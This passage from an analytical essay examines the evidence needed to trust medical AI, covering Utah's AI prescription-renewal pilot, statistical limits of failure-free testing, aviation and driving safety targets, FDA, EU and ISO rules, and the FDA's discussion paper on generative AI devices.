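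The trial itself has produced more relevant figures. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's results from the first five months as percentages, which are converted below to counts per 1,000 requests.

| The software's decision | The doctor agreed | The doctor did not |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65, because the doctor wanted more information |
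| Pass to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87, because the doctor thought it too cautious |

Overall agreement was therefore about 85%. The 87 overcautious decisions took extra time but were otherwise fairly harmless, and the Office said it welcomed caution in a new system. The 65 cases matter more because they suggest that most disagreement came from missing information. In some of them, the doctor wanted to see laboratory results. In phase 3, the software would send all 65 renewals to the pharmacy, and the monthly sample would include only about three to six of them.

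The company has since claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events, according to Nonalgorithmic. The rise could reflect better software or a different way of counting. By November, ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing the company's results for the state. They flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on each one. If these came from the fewer than 600 renewals the AI had completed, they made up at least 2% of them. A safety concern does not mean that a patient was injured, but 13 of them show that the company's figures need an outside check.

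### What 250 reviewed cases could show

If doctors found no serious error in 250 renewals, the 95% upper bound on the serious error rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/250), or about 1.2%. That rate would mean about 120 serious errors in every 10,000 renewals. Another 1,000 renewals without a serious error in phase 2 would lower the bound to about 0.24%, but in that phase patients would receive their medicines before anyone checked the renewals.

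Counting by group is better than counting all medicines together, because 250 renewals of allergy tablets would not test how the system handles heart drugs. But the groups are still broad. The metabolic class has 12 entries, including metformin, levothyroxine and a gout treatment. If 50 of its 250 cases were metformin, a clean record would give an upper bound of 5.8% for that drug. If one metformin patient in 50 has kidneys too weak for the drug, there is a 36% chance that the reviewers would see no such patient in those 50 cases.

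The reviewers may not notice when such a patient does appear, because they judge each renewal from the information that the software has gathered. A reviewer who does not ask for the woman's kidney result would approve her metformin, and the case would count as agreement with the software. Checking a pulse oximeter against another of the same model fails for much the same reason. Reviewers need information that the software did not have, so reviewing more cases would not solve this. The state could give them the full health records of a random sample of patients and compare their decisions with and without the records.

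The incident record has similar limits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the status page that still showed phase 1 in June, states that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its software and the doctors above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The Office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

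These results come from a period when a doctor had to authorise every renewal, so they show how the software and the doctor performed together. The doctor may have stopped the worst mistakes. In April, the Office refused to suspend the trial because a doctor was checking every decision.

Harm could also go unreported. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any bad outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but hospital staff treating a patient for lactic acidosis might not know that Doctronic had renewed the metformin, let alone tell the company. The agreement also exempts the software from the usual requirement to create a medical record and make it available to the patient, which could make it harder to trace the harm to the renewal. Doctronic would do better to contact a sample of patients a few weeks after each renewal and ask about hospital visits and new test results.

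Finally, the agreement does not restart the count towards the threshold of 250 after a software update, even though Doctronic promised in its proposal to improve the system continuously. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, worries that once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny that the first version received.

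### Who has the authority to prescribe?

State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. Utah waived its own requirements for the trial, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). However, the agency has since published its discussion paper on generative AI devices. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told AP that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to a non-human. He does not oppose AI prescribing, but he wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

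The state's medical board learned of the trial only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial to be suspended immediately, arguing that every renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. According to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), Smith had told an earlier meeting, "I'm just very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths." Doctors also learned that they could not keep their prescriptions out of the trial, because the state leaves that choice to patients.

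The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the Office could change or cancel the trial if it did not meet its safety benchmarks, and it invited the board to examine the data. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the Office, and outside evaluators will vet new proposals. These changes improve on the original arrangement, in which five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the trial. The state has also approved renewal services from two other companies, Legion Health and August AI. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the August AI trial.

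Responsibility for a harmful renewal is less settled. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and the agreement preserves patients' right to sue. But in May, the Office found that the company's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed removing the denial and lifting the cap for renewals. Jaiswal and colleagues still reported a damages cap at the end of August, along with a clause requiring individual arbitration. The Office has since said that companies in its programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

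The Office also assures patients that every renewal has a licensed doctor's name on it and that the licensing standards for those doctors are "untouched". The second assurance is hard to reconcile with the agreement Doctronic signed. Under that agreement, the state's licensing division will not act against a doctor solely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient.

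## What evidence medicine, aviation and driving require

Utah requires 250 reviewed prescriptions before doctors stop checking a group of medicines in advance, but it has not said what rate of serious errors would be too high. Aviation regulators do set a limit, but it is so low that no test can show it has been met, so they must decide what other evidence to accept. Medicine has the same problem, but it is seldom expressed in numbers there.

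| | Aviation | Driving | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Each catastrophic failure is extremely improbable | The risk is not unreasonable | The device is safe and effective for its intended use |
| Unit of exposure | Flight hour | Mile or hour | No common unit (a reading, a patient, an operation) |
| Tolerated rate | One in a billion per flight hour for each kind of catastrophic failure | Mostly the developer's choice, often based on human drivers | Usually none, because regulators weigh benefit against risk |
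| Evidence before release | Failure analysis, controlled development, bench and flight tests | Scenario tests, simulation, test driving, sometimes a safety case | Comparison with an existing device, bench tests, sometimes a clinical study |
| Duties after release | Report failures, and correct the whole fleet when ordered | Report crashes, and recall faulty or unsafe software | Report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, and sometimes collect more data |

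Driving rules vary more between countries than the rules for medicine or aviation. American manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, and the national regulator relies heavily on crash reports and recalls. The European Union approves automated vehicles before sale, and its 2022 regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 30 mph, that is about a third of the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. To show by driving alone that it meets this limit, a fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death.

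### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

The aviation target comes from accident records. In its guidance on aircraft systems, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributes about a tenth of these to aircraft systems. It then assumes that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could each destroy it:

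0.000001 × 0.1 / 100 = 0.000000001 per flight hour

The target applies to each kind of catastrophic failure. EASA assumes there are 100 kinds, a number it calls arbitrary. An aircraft that only just met the target for all 100 would have a catastrophic failure about once in 10 million hours.

By the formula for a run without failures, showing a failure rate of one in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of testing. A thousand test computers running day and night would need about 340 years. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that the usual shortcuts don't help. One shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion. But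 confirming that they fail independently would take about as much testing as the original claim. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of one program and found that they failed together far more often than independence predicts.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an assessor knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t hours without failing. Treating every failure rate as equally plausible beforehand gives this chance of surviving another s hours:

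t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. Raising it to 99% takes 99,000 hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini also considered mathematical proof, good development practice and experience with similar products. They accepted that all of these can increase confidence, but found none that could justify claiming a failure probability close to one in a billion.

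In aviation, engineers calculate failure rates for hardware, whose parts wear out in measurable ways, and add backups so that no single failure is catastrophic. They are not asked for a failure rate for software. Instead, the industry standard DO-178C requires more demanding work the worse the consequences of an error could be. At the strictest level, developers must meet 71 objectives, which include tracing each requirement to the code and thoroughly testing the code's decisions. Meeting them is good evidence that the software does what its requirements specify.

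Evidence that a system meets its requirements is much weaker evidence that the requirements are right. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from one sensor. The reading was a fault, but Boeing had specified that the software should act on a single sensor, and had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. The NTSB later found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond while also facing all the other alerts that such a sensor error sets off. Uber had made a similar assumption about its safety drivers.

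Machine learning makes the method harder to apply because nobody writes a requirement for each decision the model makes. EASA therefore asks for what it calls learning assurance in its guidance, whose second issue appeared in 2024. Developers define an operational design domain, show that their data cover it and that the trained model performs well on new data, and monitor for inputs outside the domain. The guidance covers software that assists people or works in a team with them, with more independent systems left for later. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which start with the same two kinds of software. By then, doctors' offices had been using IDx-DR without a specialist for years. This difference in caution is partly reasonable, since a mistaken eye test harms one patient and can often be corrected, but a surgical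 robot is more like an aircraft.

### Combining prior confidence with a clean run

An assessment based only on test results ignores any good reasons engineers already have to trust a design. Bayesian methods can include those reasons in a prior, which is the assessor's belief, before the test, about how likely each possible failure rate is. Few assessors can honestly specify their beliefs in that much detail, and an optimistic prior can produce an optimistic result.

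Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed a cautious alternative in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a limited belief, such as 80% confidence that a system fails in at most 1 in 1,000 uses. The assessor then reports the result for the least favourable prior distribution that fits this belief.

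Suppose the developer wants to claim a failure rate of at most 1%, and the system completes 300 trials without failing. The least favourable prior puts the 80% exactly at 1 in 1,000 and the other 20% just above 1%, where a clean run counts against it as little as possible. The confidence in the claim after the trials is:

0.8 × 0.999^300 / (0.8 × 0.999^300 + 0.2 × 0.99^300) ≈ 0.593 / (0.593 + 0.010) ≈ 98%

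The number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence in the 1% claim depends on the starting belief:

| Initial confidence in a rate of 1 in 1,000 or better | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 50% | 326 |

The ordinary formula gives 299 trials, but its 95% confidence level reflects how often the method would mislead, not how confident we should be in this system. If initial confidence in the system is weak, the conservative method requires more trials than the ordinary formula.

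If the developer wanted to claim a rate of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1%, no number of clean trials would raise the confidence above 80%. The remaining 20% of the probability could fall on rates just above 1 in 1,000, where a clean run is almost as likely as at rates just below it. Testing raises confidence only when the initial belief is about a lower rate than the final claim.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied a version of the method to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), and argued that strong evidence about a car's design could reduce the number of test miles it needs. Strong design evidence should likewise reduce the testing a medical device needs, but only if the 80% is well justified. For an insulin pump, a hazard analysis by engineers and intensive-care nurses, with a test for each hazard, might justify it. Doctronic's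 developers could not justify it by showing that the software had agreed with doctors who saw the same incomplete record. The trials still have to resemble real use.

### American approval by comparison

The FDA asks for reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective, and sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most devices in the middle class reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The comparison covers intended use, technological characteristics and performance, and does not always require a clinical study. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, most of them cleared through 510(k).

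Comparison works well for a small change to a device that doctors understand. But a new device can inherit an old insufficiency, such as an oximeter's accuracy varying with skin colour, if the tests for both overlook it. Performance can also decline from one product to the next. Suppose reviewers compare a new eye-screening program with an older one that has 87% sensitivity, and accept a result up to 2 points lower. If they compare each later program with the one before it and allow the same margin, the fifth program in the series could have a sensitivity of 79%. Reviewers can prevent this by also setting a fixed minimum.

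When a device has no suitable predecessor and its risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can ask the FDA for a new De Novo classification. The FDA then writes special controls that the device and later devices of the same type must meet. IDx-DR and Control-IQ both reached the market this way. Innolitics' *Delivery Date AI* reproduces the controls for software that predicts a delivery date from images. They require a hazard analysis, a detailed description of the algorithm's inputs, outputs and limitations, and labelling that states the intended patients, users and clinical environment. These requirements cover much of an operating domain. Special controls are therefore a practical way to address functional insufficiencies, but the FDA writes them for the first device of a type, before anyone has much experience of using it.

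The highest class normally needs premarket approval, in which the manufacturer has to prove the device's safety and effectiveness directly.

Software also changes after it goes on sale. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes, the tests each must pass and the effect on risk, and the FDA agrees to the plan in advance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) traces the first such plans to 2020, before Congress had authorised them. A maker of eye-screening software could, for example, agree to add a second camera only after a new study of a stated size. Such a plan is better than treating the old results as proof about the new version. However, it can't cover a change that nobody planned, and the agreed tests will miss a new weakness if they never trigger it.

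After release, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause them. American rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. An oximeter that reads 4 points too high on some patients but meets its overall accuracy limit might not count as malfunctioning. The manufacturer would still have to report a serious injury, but only if somebody linked it to the reading.

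### Europe and the United Kingdom

European law is stricter about some of the same devices. The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. It also lists closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators as class III examples, because they assess the patient as well as deliver the treatment. The FDA put the category it created for Control-IQ in the middle of its three device classes.

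In the EU, an independent organisation called a notified body reviews all but the lowest-risk medical devices. Manufacturers must evaluate the clinical evidence and keep updating that evaluation with data from the device's use. Class III devices generally also need a clinical investigation. The medical device regulation requires an acceptable balance of benefit and risk but sets no general limit on failure rates. The AI Act is due to add duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems, but these duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

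Great Britain's rules are based on regulations from 2002, which the government has been updating in stages. Stricter duties to monitor devices and report incidents took effect in June 2025. Great Britain also accepts many devices that carry the European CE mark, and Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. None of these rules sets a British or European equivalent of the aviation target.

### Three devices out of 1,357

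Authorisation does not usually require evidence that a device helps patients live longer or recover better. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for such evidence on every AI device authorised in the United States up to 5 December 2025. He compiled a list of devices from the FDA's database and a catalogue kept by the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute, then searched for matching trials on ClinicalTrials.gov and publications on PubMed, the main index of medical research.

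| Evidence linked to the device | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| An evaluation of patient-centred outcomes, such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the studies (62%) were observational, and many had small, uniform patient groups. Lunde blames this on the reliance on comparison with earlier devices, financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals. He also warns that other countries often treat American clearance as sufficient, so a device can reach poorer health systems without anyone testing it there. Google's experience in Thai clinics shows why local testing matters.

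The exact counts may be too low, because matching depends on finding the same product in several databases and can miss a trial registered under an earlier name or in another country. The count of twelve devices with a peer-reviewed publication looks especially low. In 2021, van Leeuwen and colleagues found peer-reviewed evidence for 36 of 100 AI products for radiology on the European market. Lunde's figure may cover only publications tied to the registered trials.

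Not every device needs a trial of patient outcomes. For software that makes a scan less grainy, it may be enough to show that the scan remains accurate, but judging a program that recommends sepsis treatment requires knowing whether patients do better. An evaluation limited to deaths, illness and readmissions might not count a trial like Control-IQ's, which measured glucose.

Even so, only a very large undercount would change the main finding, that a hospital can learn little from a device's authorisation about whether it helps patients. The other 1,354 devices are not necessarily unsafe. Outcome trials are also poor at finding rare hazards, since a trial that showed a clear average benefit could easily include no patient with the condition that triggers the hazard.

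### What ISO/TS 24971-2 adds

ISO 14971, the medical risk standard, applies to all these devices but was not written with machine learning in mind. ISO published a companion document, ISO/TS 24971-2, in June 2026, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). It explains how to apply the existing risk management process to data, training, testing and bias. It does not create a new process or expand the requirements of ISO 14971, according to the final draft, which went to a vote in February (ISO, 2026).

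Some of the advice addresses functional insufficiencies directly. The people who manage risk should understand what the data "actually mean in clinical practice", and the team should include someone who knows the clinical workflow. Such a person could have told the developers of a sepsis program that the recorded fluid balance omits some of what patients lose. ISO also advises manufacturers to set acceptance criteria at the start of development, so that test results don't influence them. It treats these criteria as separate from those for acceptable risk, so a model can reach its target accuracy and still be too dangerous to use.

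The draft has one annex of example hazards and another, nine pages long, on identifying hazards and the characteristics that affect safety. Both can help a team think of causes other than a broken part. A two-page annex covers devices with a level of autonomy. The introduction describes autonomy as the ability to generate treatment options, choose one and carry it out with little or no action by the user, and refers to the IEC's report on degrees of autonomy. ISO concludes that human oversight is critical. That is sensible for most current devices, but it doesn't answer the harder question of what evidence would justify less oversight. All the annexes are informative, so they give guidance but set no requirements.

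The document does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI, which produces new text or images instead of choosing from a fixed set of answers. ISO 14971 still covers these devices, so their makers have the general duties without the additional guidance. A list of typical hazards for a model that measures tumours would be of limited use for one that can answer almost any question, so the exclusion is understandable, but it leaves out some of the systems that most need guidance.

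### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

In November 2024, the FDA consulted its advisers about devices whose outputs are "potentially unbounded". On 18 August 2026, it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with comments due by 19 October. The agency stresses that the document is for discussion, proposes no change in policy and does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses.

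The paper sorts each function of a device on two axes. One is what the function does, and the other is how serious the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's examples, which include these:

| Function | Activity | Place on the risk grid |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Information | Low |
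| Advises on changing a background insulin dose | Information that directs action | High |
| Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection | Autonomous action | Lower than the stroke example |
| Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke | Autonomous action | Higher than the antibiotic example |

The grid improves on judging risk by autonomy alone, because advice about insulin can be more dangerous than a simple action. In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the agency also notes that people may be unable to check a measurement themselves. For example, a pulse oximeter, which is not generative AI, only displays a number, but a nurse cannot easily tell when that number is too high.

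In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, arguing that less supervision makes harm from a wrong output more likely. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a device's autonomy does not show how often its output is wrong. An accurate autonomous device may do less harm than an inaccurate one that only gives advice.

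Evaluation before release would have two parts. The first is benchmarking, which tests the finished product on large sets of prepared cases, without patients. The FDA models this on medical training, because examiners cannot test a doctor on every situation either. The FDA suggests ten areas to test, and developers would choose among them according to the device's use and risk. They include recognising emergencies, staying within scope, admitting uncertainty, asking for missing information, adjusting doses for poor kidney function, performing well across different groups of patients, and pausing for human approval before an irreversible step. A request to renew a metformin prescription could test several of these at once.

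Exams are weaker evidence for software than for doctors. An exam can sample a doctor's knowledge because examiners can assume a great deal, including that the doctor will notice a patient who is swollen or struggling to breathe. Software may answer every exam question correctly and still lack information or common sense that no examiner thought to test. The FDA warned in 2025 that retrospective tests and static benchmarks are not designed to predict performance in changing real-world conditions (Law, 2025, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*). The discussion paper also acknowledges that public benchmarks may be unrepresentative or may already be in a model's training data.

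The second part, clinical confirmation, is meant to close some of that gap. The FDA lists five approaches, roughly in order of rigour:

1. Run the device on past patients' data.
2. Run it silently alongside normal care.
3. Let trained actors consult it as patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its output on real cases.
5. Conduct a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

The approaches reveal different problems. An actor playing a patient can find out whether a renewal program includes a question about kidney disease, but will test the case of a patient who doesn't know they have the disease only if the scriptwriter thinks of it. Clinicians judging real cases will also overlook that patient if they see only the information the software had. A prospective study could find such patients by testing everyone's blood. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory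 Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study, and is considering letting qualified outside organisations run parts of the assessment.

### Trading tests before release for monitoring afterwards

The paper's most consequential idea is that the FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring. Companies would repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for changes in performance. Innolitics argues strongly for this trade, saying that a study before release covers one version and one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company, whereas monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has an interest, since it advises device makers and lobbied for this approach, but its point about unpredicted failures is sound.

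Patients may be harmed before monitoring reveals a problem. Suppose a device makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 cases, clinicians review 5% of cases, and they recognise half of the errors they see. On average, they would review 2,000 cases before recognising the first error. By then, the device would have handled 40,000 patients and made about 40 serious errors. If clinicians instead reviewed 2,000 cases from a silent trial, they could expect to recognise the same error before the device affected anyone's care. Monitoring is therefore a good way to gather evidence that only wide use can provide, but a poor substitute for a silent trial when a few thousand cases would be enough.

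Lenz raises a more basic objection. Benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for verification (checking a product against its requirements) and validation (checking that it meets users' needs). The FDA discusses how to measure performance against acceptance criteria, but not how developers should work out the requirements behind those criteria. For functional insufficiencies, this is the paper's most important omission. A system could score perfectly against requirements that omit kidney function and still renew metformin unsafely. Lenz also doubts that the FDA will accept the trade, because it offered something similar in earlier guidance and, in her experience, has been reluctant to use it.

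Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that the FDA's approach would almost certainly require changes to the statute. Covington points out that the FDA does not say how much evidence each part of the risk grid would require, how the grid relates to the three existing device classes, or which software counts as a device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (19 October 2026) supports the two axes but asks the FDA to refine them, and warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful products.

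RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. While comments were still open, Rick Abramson, director of the agency's digital health centre, said the goal was "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Such guidance could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later.

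Developers can limit a generative model's role in decisions. Innolitics describes an UpDoc product, cleared in December 2025, in which a language model talks to the patient but a fixed protocol determines the decision. This design makes the decision much easier to test, though the protocol can still omit something important. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FDA does not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, but the two sources may differ on whether a product like UpDoc's counts.

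### Does medicine need its own ISO 21448?

The best argument against a separate medical standard is that ISO 14971 already covers harm from a device that works as designed, both before and after release. Doctors already know that a patient on an insulin pump is in danger if their feeding stops, and that metformin is dangerous for patients with weak kidneys, so a careful team could find both hazards without a new standard. If a team misses them because it has no clinicians, another standard will not necessarily lead it to include one.

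The car standard also does not supply everything that medicine lacks. It leaves developers to choose most of their own targets, and it could not have made Uber act on what its safety drivers already knew about pedestrians. The limits of a general standard are even clearer with the pulse oximeter. Researchers had reported its bias by 2005, so the most direct remedy was a stricter accuracy test for oximeters.

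But ISO 14971 makes it too easy to stop looking for hazards early. Before release, manufacturers must address known and foreseeable hazards, and one that hasn't looked very hard can sincerely call the rest unforeseeable. A team listing hazards for Google's eye software in Thailand might have recorded "unreadable picture", noted that the software safely rejects such pictures, and stopped there. Under the car standard's approach, the team would also have asked what makes pictures unreadable and how often those conditions occur where the software will be used. A few days of taking pictures in dim clinics could have revealed that about a fifth would be unreadable.

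ISO/TS 24971-2 narrows this gap for machine learning by adding prompts about hazards, data and clinical work, but it adds no requirements and does not cover generative AI. BS 30440, a 2023 British standard for validating AI in health care, covers the stages from early development to monitoring, but following a general validation standard is not the same as searching systematically for triggering conditions.

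A short supplement to ISO 14971 would suit medicine much better than a straight copy of the car standard, because medicine has no equivalent of the mile and must also weigh a device's benefit to the patient. The supplement could require manufacturers to state the quality and origin of the inputs a device needs, list the conditions that could make its normal behaviour dangerous, and test each one or explain why they can't. Before release, they would also have to state what evidence they have about scenarios nobody has identified, and how they will look for more. Standards for particular devices could then add numerical criteria, as the FDA has proposed for oximeters. This would create more work for manufacturers, especially small ones, but a thorough application of ISO 14971 should already involve most of it.
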